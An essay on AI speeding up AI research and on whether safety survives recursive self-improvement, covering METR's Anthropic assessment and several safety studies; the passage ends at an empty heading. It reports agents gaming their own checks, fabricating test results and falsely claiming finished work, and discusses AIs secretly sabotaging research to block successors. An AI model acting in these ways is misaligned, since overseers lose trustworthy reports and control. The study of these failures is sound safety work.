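| Figure | What Anthropic measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 per cent | Share of the lines merged into its code in May 2026 that it could attribute to Claude | A share of lines is not a rate of progress |
| 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | It counts quantity, not value |
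| 52 times | Average speed-up when its Mythos Preview model rewrote code for training a small AI model | It depends on how slow the original code was |
| 64 per cent | Share of 129 selected moments at which a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's | Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had gone astray |
| 26 per cent | Share of its AI research and development that Claude led in August 2026, under human supervision | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

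The 52-fold speed-up is impressive compared with Claude Opus 4, which reached about threefold in May 2025. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speed-up of real training. People also set the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and AI does best at problems set up this way.

Choosing the next step in an investigation is closer to the judgment that people still supply. Anthropic found sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. The models' success rate rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. At 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, a judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, these results imply that the model would beat researchers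 more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researchers' choices were weak. The rise over five months is still good evidence that this skill is improving.

The 26 per cent comes from Anthropic's R&D index, which measures who leads the work, so it can rise quickly without research speeding up by as much. If it were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times faster. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger, but the index does not measure that gain.

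### From eight times the code to faster research

Kwa estimated how much faster research becomes when engineers produce eight times as much code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The result hardly changes when Kwa varies how well code can replace other work. If code replaces it poorly, researchers spend less time coding, so eight times the code implies that AI made each hour of coding about 23 times more productive. The freed hours go to thinking and experiments, and output rises 2.75-fold. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, the gain per hour is only about fourfold, and output rises 3.07-fold.

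The eightfold rise is also evidence against the strictest version of Amdahl's law. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers who spent half their time coding would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much code. Either the other work limits research less strictly than that, or much of the new code is worth little.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In an early METR trial, programmers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range, and allowing for AI helping less with high-stakes code, gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. People also write programs they would never have bothered with before, which Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks". Anthropic reports that Claude shipped over 800 fixes in April, which the engineer in charge said would have taken a person four years. But if nobody would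 have spent that long on them, the fixes were not worth four years of research.

Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make research as a whole about 1.7 times faster. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are larger and less reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. But in METR's early trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and judged that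 it provided little evidence about overall risk.

Controlled trials have become harder to run as programmers have come to depend on AI. In an update on its second trial, METR (2026) reported that some developers and tasks were dropping out, and that the speed-up might be much higher among those missing. The people who gain most from AI may be the least willing to spend half of a trial working without it.

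### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

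METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

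METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd had suggested that an unusually large increase in compute might explain a jump in Anthropic's scores early in 2026. He also suggested that Anthropic was catching up after falling behind on the index, and he doubted that AI-assisted research was the cause.

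Catching up remains a possible explanation. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it calls this figure very uncertain. Non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. A new training method can speed up progress even if AI does not help with the research, and this seems to have happened before. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved about two to three times as fast as others.

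The index measures A, the software level in the growth model, only indirectly. It mostly covers tasks that a computer can check, where AI research has been going best, and it reflects computing power as well as software. If growing computing power supplied half of the earlier progress and has continued at the same pace, a 1.9-fold overall speed-up means that software is contributing about 2.8 times as much progress as before.

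### Why Anthropic reported less than METR did

Anthropic had been publishing lower figures. In April, its report on Mythos Preview described AI's contribution as "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 still found no sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

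The September and November findings are mostly consistent because they measure different things. Anthropic asked whether AI itself had doubled the pace for a sustained period, while METR's 1.9 includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, its contribution is a speed-up of about 1.7, less than a doubling. METR's data also included newer models that Anthropic had not released, and a later Anthropic report, on its Haiku 5.5 model, gave 1.7 without those models. The intervals are also wide enough that "at least 1.5" and 1.9 do not conflict.

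Anthropic's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was still less informative than it could have been, because it gave readers little sense of how close the company thought it was to that level. Brinsa reports that a private version of the August report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had already passed two, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

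The difference affects Anthropic's safety policy, which has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Kwa had raised a deeper problem with a twofold threshold, which is that it could be triggered too late. If Greenblatt's formula is right, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before AI doubled the overall pace of research, and by then AI would be doing over 90 per cent of the coding. The threshold also excludes gains from extra computing power, so if computing power grew eightfold in the meantime, research would be moving about five times as fast by the time the threshold was reached.

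Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable ground for hiding methods, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR says that both it and Anthropic's researchers struggled to interpret the evidence.

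METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's best internal model were saying in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR is more confident in its scepticism about such staff estimates, and treats the polls as very weak evidence.

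### Agents that do research alone

The acceleration at Anthropic comes mainly from people working with AI. A self-sustaining loop would need much less human help, because the number of human researchers does not double when the software becomes twice as good.

The evidence on unassisted research is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The judges also already had their own answers in mind, though they knew the questions better than anyone. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026),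 the technology writer Ramez Naam also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Agents do better when a computer can score every attempt. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites the code of another research agent. This code, called the *harness*, surrounds a language model and controls what the model tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work. In each round, the rewriting agent proposes a new version of the harness, and the system tests it on a set of AI engineering tasks with a fixed budget. The system keeps the new version only if it beats the current best on data that the agent under test never sees.

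In an eight-day run without human involvement, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent the company's engineers had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one. Because every version had the same budget, the gains came from better use of resources. This result gives some support to the view that research skill can replace chips, at least for tasks of this size.

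Despite the paper's title, this run did not test whether improvement speeds itself up. The human-built agent proposed the rewrites, and neither it nor the underlying language models changed during the run, so there was no reason to expect acceleration. There was also no sign of it. The run accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and two further runs accepted only two and four.

Srikanth and colleagues then put one of the new agents in charge of proposing rewrites, the step that would make the process fully recursive. It found further improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better than the human-built agent, and repeating the test enough times was too expensive. The researchers work for Weco AI, which makes both agents, so an independent repeat would be especially useful.

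### What a self-sustaining loop would look like

The direct sign that AI research sustains its own acceleration would be a series of software doublings, each quicker than the last, while the developer's chips and human staff stayed the same. A single doubling of the pace would not be enough, because the pace could rise once, as researchers adopt a better tool, and then stay level or fall. Companies will not freeze spending on chips and staff for this test, so evaluators would have to record how much computing power and labour went into each doubling and subtract their effect.

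They should also measure software efficiency directly, for example by tracking how much computing a developer needs to train a model to a fixed score. A rising benchmark index could instead reflect larger training runs or a change in the kinds of tasks that models practise.

The signal would be slow to appear. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes only 13 per cent less time than the last, so it takes five doublings for the doubling time to halve. If efficiency triples every year at first, those five doublings would take nearly two and a half years. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is about as wide as the change four or five doublings would bring, so researchers using estimates as rough as today's could miss the start of an explosion or report one that was not happening.

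An experiment could give an answer sooner. Evaluators would give successive generations of AI the same chips and the same number of days to improve a piece of AI software without human help. Each generation would start from the previous one's version, so the remaining improvements would be harder to find. If the proportional gains grew from one generation to the next over many runs, the AI would be getting better at research faster than the research was getting harder. If the gains shrank, the AI would not be improving fast enough to offset the growing difficulty, even if each generation was better at research than the last.

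A small version of this test might not predict what happens at the frontier, where experiments need far more chips. Developers could check this by publishing the doubling times of their own software, along with the growth in their research computing and staff. Readers would learn little about the developers' methods from those numbers, so McCandlish's worry about a roadmap is a much weaker reason to keep them secret.

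## Does safe behaviour survive repeated self-improvement?

Faster progress would be less worrying if each new system reliably kept the safe behaviour of the one before. Favaro and Clark warned that small faults might instead grow from one generation to the next. Repeated losses of safe behaviour, each too minor to stop the work, could then produce a system that nobody would have approved at the start.

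### How small risks add up

Suppose a system has a safety property, such as honestly reporting its own mistakes, and each new generation keeps it with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The property then survives *n* generations with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 after 10 generations and 0.61 after 50. By the 69th generation, it is more likely than not to have disappeared. A developer would need a probability of about 0.999 per generation to give the property a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 generations.

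Nobody has measured the real probability, and the result depends heavily on assuming that each generation's outcome is independent of the others. If a training method instead either always preserves honesty or always destroys it, with a 99 per cent chance that it preserves it, then honesty has a 0.99 probability of surviving 50 generations, the same as for one. The outcome could be worse than in either case if a method that works on today's models fails on much more capable ones. A long run of successes would then be poor evidence about the next generation.

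Developers can also test each generation and repair any faults they find. In the table, every generation again has a 1 per cent chance of picking one up, and every repair works.

| Testing between generations | Chance that the property holds after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| Tests catch 90 per cent of new faults and never find the rest | 0.95 |
| Each round of tests has a fresh 90 per cent chance of finding any fault, old or new | 0.999 |
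| The same, but the tests cannot detect a fifth of faults at all | 0.90 |

Repeated testing works extremely well if each round is a new chance to find old faults, but faults that the tests always miss accumulate. After 200 generations the figure in the last row falls to 0.67, while the one above it stays at 0.999. Catching every detectable fault instead of 90 per cent of them would barely change the last row. Training may also increase the share of faults that are undetectable, because developers remove only the faults they can see.

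### Agents that lost their caution

Self-improvement can wear away safe behaviour even when nobody attacks the system. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They tested four things an agent can change: its model's parameters, its memory, its tools and its workflow (how it arranges the steps of a task).

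The clearest result concerns the memory of a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model. The agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that had helped. Beforehand, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. With its notes in view and the model's parameters unchanged, it refused 54.4 per cent, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

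A simulated customer-service agent changed more abruptly. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed.

In a related test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good ratings in those memories, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the memories, none of the models behaved unsafely. The test shows how easily misleading memories can sway a model, but because the researchers chose them, it does not show how often agents would form such memories by themselves.

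Changes to parameters had a slower effect. Shao and colleagues followed two models through 200 steps of Absolute Zero training, in which a model practises on puzzles it sets itself. The models' safety declined gradually, even when the practice material contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, no longer avoided phishing websites.

An automatic search for a better coding workflow also reduced the refusal rate from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The search had settled on writing three answers and combining them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, and more detail can make an answer to a harmful request more damaging.

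The evidence on tools is weaker. In 25 test cases, agents created or reused tools unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time on average, but there was no earlier, safer version to compare them with, so this does not show a decline in safety.

Simple repairs helped but did not restore the original behaviour. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Some extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to only 62.75 per cent. Prompting had its largest effect on agents importing software from the internet. The best of them rejected 7 per cent of projects with hidden malicious code at first, and 69 per cent after being told to check for danger.

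### A system that gamed its own test

The original Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs would guarantee that the machine kept any property they covered. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing, because in practice most changes to an AI system can't be proved beneficial.

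Their system starts with one coding agent built on a fixed language model. In each round it picks a parent from its archive, usually a high scorer with few descendants. The parent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version takes a short test of 10 programming tasks and, if it passes, a longer one. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a standard set of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes instead, progress soon tapered off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents.

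The self-improvement process preserved the ability to edit code by discarding every version that had lost it, but it did not score versions for safety. The researchers confined the agents to isolated environments, monitored the changes and found no evidence of harmful behaviour, though the agents had little opportunity for it.

In another experiment, which ran for 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the same process to try to correct a form of dishonesty. When its input is very long, the Claude model behind the agents sometimes makes up the results of a software test it never ran. The researchers used an automatic check to score how well each version avoided this. Two versions scored highly, one of them perfectly. But the researchers also report that an agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem, and that such gaming was more common when the agents could see the checking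 code.

A gamed score does more damage in a self-improvement loop than in a single test, because high scorers are more likely to become parents. A version that cheats successfully may therefore have more descendants than one that does not cheat.

### How faults pass from one version to the next

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) describes six ways self-improvement can make a system less safe. These can overlap, and a single change may produce several of them.

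| Form of decline | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent drift | A research agent comes to prefer publishable findings to reliable ones |
| Accumulating errors | An inaccurate summary becomes the basis for later skills |
| Contaminated experience | A false memory of permission leads to unauthorised actions |
| Eroding safety | A model becomes more capable but refuses fewer harmful requests |
| Distorted selection | A biased judge keeps approving unsafe changes |
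| Inherited risk | A model passes on a trait through the data it generates |

They also identify five places where such changes can occur: the agent's stored material, the model's parameters, the tests and feedback, the hardware and basic software, and the procedure that makes further changes. A fault in that procedure is especially serious because a weakened rule for approving skills affects every later skill, while an unsafe skill affects only the tasks that use it.

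Selection can make a process less safe even if the average proposal does not change. In an example from the paper, one proposed update leads to harmful actions in 10 per cent of cases and another in 30 per cent. Choosing between them at random would give an average of 20 per cent. If the riskier update also does better on the task, selecting by task score alone will always favour it, and the rate will be 30 per cent. To measure this effect, developers would have to keep the rejected proposals and test them too.

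A fault may persist after its source is removed. If a coding agent gets around a permission check, stores the trick as a skill and uses it to generate training data, deleting the skill doesn't change the next model trained on that data. Gong and colleagues therefore want developers to record where each change came from and what depends on it. They also propose running two copies of a system from the same starting point, one that keeps changing and one with a particular kind of change switched off. A difference in safety between the copies would be much better evidence that this kind of change affects safety than a decline in one system, which might have other causes.

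### From small agents to frontier models

No published experiment has tracked a safety property through many generations of frontier models. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the AI safety studies they cite do not necessarily show that risk builds up under recursive self-improvement. Shao and colleagues mostly let agents improve at their tasks and measured safety afterwards. A frontier developer, by contrast, can add safety training and reject a model that fails its tests. Some of their agents also started from models with little safety training to lose. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the underlying model never changed, so its values could not drift.

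A company that trains each new model from scratch also removes one way for behaviour to pass between models, because the new model does not copy the old one's parameters. But data and code still carry over, and the tests may too. Gong and colleagues discuss one study which found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output does not mention it. Another study they discuss found that hidden behaviour which researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived later safety training.

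Size alone does not seem to protect a system. The coding agent that lost almost half its refusals used a very large model. GPT-5 handled the misleading memories best, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled them worst despite its strong abilities. The exact percentages probably say little about frontier training. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because frontier developers also reward task success, which is easier to measure than safety.

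### Putting safety checks inside the loop

The same kind of loop can make a model safer if it selects for safety. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which automated attackers try to get harmful answers from a model in each round. The system then tests several ways of training the model to resist the successful attacks, first in small-scale trials and then at full scale. To qualify, a candidate must be safer than the current model, still follow instructions well, and not refuse too many harmless requests. The safest candidate that qualifies replaces the current model. If none qualifies, the loop stops.

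The researchers tried this on four models. They also tested a multi-turn attack that was not used in the training, and its average success rate fell from 86 per cent before training to 31 per cent after. The attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the frontier models in the comparison.

The gate compares a candidate's instruction-following and refusals with those of the original model as well as the previous one, which would be useful in any self-improving system. If a rule allowed each version to lose 1 per cent of its predecessor's score, 50 versions could lose 39 per cent in total without breaking it. A limit of 1 per cent below the original score would stop the decline almost at once. Developers who use self-improvement to increase capability could also compare safety scores with those of the original model.

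ReSI deals with an easier problem than full self-improvement, because only the model changes while the search procedure and the tests stay fixed. A model with a hidden aim might also pass the gate, since resisting manipulative users is different from having acceptable aims. Gong and colleagues recommend that no system be able to approve its own changes or alter the authority that approves them. They add that a second AI model is not necessarily an independent judge, because it may share the first one's blind spots.

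### Letting AI do the safety research

If AI speeds up research in general, it may also speed up AI safety research. Anthropic tested this in April 2026 on a standard alignment problem, training a strong model with answers from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is how much of the gap the strong model closes between its weak teacher's performance and the performance it would reach if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap and AI agents closed 97 per cent, though the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

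In August the company followed this with a study of ten alignment failures. Zheng and colleagues write that automated researchers have already developed training methods that reduce *well-characterised* failures. These are failures that somebody has already found and worked out how to recognise. Once a failure can be scored, agents can run experiments faster than people can. This would help with the detectable faults in the table of 50 generations, but those do the least damage in the long run.

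A more ambitious plan uses each generation of agents to judge whether the next is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, explain how this could fail even if no agent is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. The four researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, expect that some tasks in the plan will have no clear test of success and that people will systematically misjudge them. An agent that learns from human approval on such tasks will also learn people's mistakes.

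One such task is deciding what can be inferred from an experiment about a future system. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. The Anthropic agents' score of 97 per cent came from a substitute of this kind, and could not by itself show whether the method would work at full scale.

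Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose five studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but it could be 1 in 10 if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Agents with the same parameters and training data are likely to repeat one another's mistakes, so a thousand AI-written studies might contain much less independent evidence than they seem to.

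Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains errors too, but they expect AI's errors to be harder to spot. Training for approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py` and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Eventually AI's arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. Models already misreport their work. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, the model falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples.

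This is a stronger argument against trusting an AI's overall verdict on safety than against using AI to run experiments. If development continues at its present speed, there may be too little safety research without automation. Bowkis and colleagues do not reject automation, but they want better ways to train agents on tasks that people judge badly. One is to train agents on easier tasks and learn to predict when the skill will carry over to harder ones. Another is to break a hard judgment into parts that people can check, although this does not yet solve the problem of combining pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

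Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that if people let AI do all later alignment research, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. From then on, the combined system is either aligned with humanity or not, and no human judgment will correct it. In the compounding model, the people who hand over the work choose the survival probability for every later generation at once.

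Conitzer's conclusion does not apply if people keep real power to intervene. But he doubts that they could keep up with a very fast or complicated process, and compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members disagreed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes. If the process starts anyway, he would prefer some automated alignment research to none, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

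### Whether an AI would want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib suggests that a capable AI might refuse to improve itself. He argues that Bostrom's reasons for thinking powerful AI is dangerous to people would also make a more capable successor a threat to an existing AI. He uses words such as "fear" only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

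Training a successor on the same reward would not ensure that it shares the original AI's values. Suppose people reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting is quicker and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but it is a failure by the first AI's standards, and the two compete for metal.

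Whether an AI would refrain from self-improvement depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers the order in which these abilities appear.

| Order of abilities | What the AI would do | Salib's initial rating of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improve for a while, then stop until it can align a successor | Moderate |
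| Improve, align, recognise | Improve without stopping | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Wait until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Wait until it can do both | Low |
| Align, then the others in either order | Improve as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because most people can understand why a more powerful AI might be dangerous, but only a few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Alignment would be likely to come before self-improvement only if it were fairly easy, which would also be good news for people.

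However, an AI that recognises a danger will avoid it only if it also has lasting goals that it would act to protect and enough control over its work to refuse. Today's models help to build their successors when developers ask them to, and AI research at Anthropic has sped up. This does not refute Salib's prediction, because people still direct that work, but it means the prediction offers little protection while developers want progress and their systems cooperate. Salib accepts that people could continue the work themselves, or use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals.

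Salib's argument is also weaker for an AI that expects its developer to replace it anyway. Refusing to help would not prevent a successor, whereas helping might let the AI influence the successor's values. The argument is weaker, too, for an AI whose goals do not refer to itself. If it wants diseases cured, no matter who cures them, copies of itself would help instead of competing with it. Salib expects self-referring goals to be normal because training rewards a system for what it does itself, but that is a guess about what systems learn.

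Even if Salib is right, the result might not be safe for people. He suggests that a few capable AIs might cooperate to stop humans from building better ones by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. That could prevent an intelligence explosion, but people would already have lost control of those AIs. People might not notice, because sabotaged research can look much like research that has become harder.

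## Does restraint help if others do not join?

A developer may think self-improvement too dangerous to start and still start it, because a rival will probably do so anyway. People often call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to see their own position this way. Some people rejected the comparison at the October 2026 safety meeting that Conitzer attended, and he then worked out when it holds.

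### Conitzer's game

Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). Each player that starts RSI gains 1 but does expected damage *d* to both players. (Conitzer calls the damage *r*, but here *r* already stands for the returns to research.) An *equilibrium* is an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

| *d* | Do the risks add up? | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts | Equilibrium |
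|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | 0 each | Both start |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | 0 each | Both start |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Neither starts |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | 0 each | Both start, or neither does |

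If the risks add up, two starts do twice the damage of one. Starting then changes a player's own result by 1 − *d*, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player starts if *d* is below 1. When both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*d*, which is worse than 0 if *d* is above 1/2. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if *d* is between 1/2 and 1. Both players gain from the race if *d* is below 1/2, and starting hurts even the player who does it if *d* is above 1.

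Conitzer reports that most people at the meeting would have put *d* much higher than 3/2. If they are right and the risks add up, a company that races is mistaken about its own interests, and persuading it of the danger would be enough to stop it.

The last row assumes that RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it, and that nobody knows which. A second start then adds no danger. If the rival has already started, a player faces the same damage either way and may as well start too and take the gain of 1. If the rival has not started, the player does better by not starting. Racing and restraint are therefore both stable, though restraint is better for both players. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate.

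Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these extremes. If a second start adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *d* is between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt when *d* is between 1 and 2. When *d* is above 2, neither player should start, whatever the other does.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain that its rival will hold back still gains by starting, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, an agreement needs only enough confidence that the other side will hold back. With *d* = 3/2 and risks that do not add together, a player who starts loses 1/2 whatever the rival does. A player who refrains loses 3/2 if the rival starts and nothing otherwise, so refraining is better if the chance of the rival starting is below a third. With *d* = 10, refraining is better if that chance is below 90 per cent. Someone who thinks RSI is extremely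 dangerous should therefore hold back even when a rival will probably go ahead.

### The house that might be flammable

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with two tenants who share a house. The builders may have used extremely flammable materials, in which case a single candle will burn it down. Both tenants like candles. Neither would light one if they lived there alone, but if one tenant lights candles every evening, the other gains no safety by not lighting any.

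He calls this outcome crazy and asks how two sensible people could reach it. His best explanation is habit. The tenants have always lit tiny candles without harm, so when the shops one day have only very large ones, each still expects the other to light one. Similarly, AI companies are used to everyone pressing ahead with less ambitious methods, so they expect everyone to press ahead with RSI too.

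If that is right, the arrival of the large candles is a good moment for the tenants to talk. AI developers have no such clear moment, because they hand research over to AI gradually. Conitzer points out that people could create one by defining a red line. He also worries that his story makes the danger from AI sound better understood than it is, since everybody knows what a house fire does.

### What the game leaves out

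The two players are identical, but real developers differ in how careful they are. Suppose a careful developer's start does expected damage of 1/2, a careless one's does 2, and the damages add up. If the careful developer starts first and the careless one follows anyway, the total is 2.5, compared with 2 if the careful one had stayed out. Starting first reduces the danger only if it prevents the careless start or protects people from its effects. A company that wants to lead for the sake of safety has to explain how its lead would do either.

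The players also agree about *d*, but real developers do not, and one optimist is enough to set off the race. Suppose the risks do not add together, and one player believes that *d* is 3/4 while the other believes it is 3/2. The first will start whatever the other does. The second, expecting this, will start too, although it thinks both would be better off if neither did.

Such disagreement is likely because people picture different outcomes. Conitzer describes three. AI might become far better at hacking and proving theorems but gain little more access to the physical world. It might run factories and robots but still reason in ways people can follow. Or it might think in ways people cannot grasp at all, so that asking people for their views would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Someone who imagines the first outcome will choose a much lower *d* than someone who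 imagines the third.

In this game, a rival's success affects a player only through the damage, but Conitzer notes that it could also have other effects, good or bad. Suppose a player loses 1/2 by falling behind. Each player's best choice stays the same, but when the risks add up, both players would now regret the race at any *d* above 1/4. Commercial and military rivalry therefore makes the prisoner's dilemma more common.

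Finally, each player in the game chooses only once, whereas companies face a similar choice with every new model. Repetition can help sustain an agreement. With *d* = 3/4 and risks that add up, a player who breaks the agreement gains 1/4 in that round but loses 1/2 in every later one if the rival retaliates by racing. The threat of retaliation deters cheating if each player cares about the next round at least a third as much as the present one. It fails if the cheating stays secret, or if a single start gives one player a permanent advantage or destroys both.

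*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by economists at MIT and Columbia, studies a race that continues over time. Jack Clark of Anthropic summarises it in his newsletter (*Import AI 468*). In its model, two companies developing their technology raise the chance of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both their incomes. Each is unsure whether the other is a rational company that might stop or one that never will. With little trust between them, disaster is certain. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria, as in the flammable house. With high trust, two rational companies almost never race forever.

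### Slowing down alone

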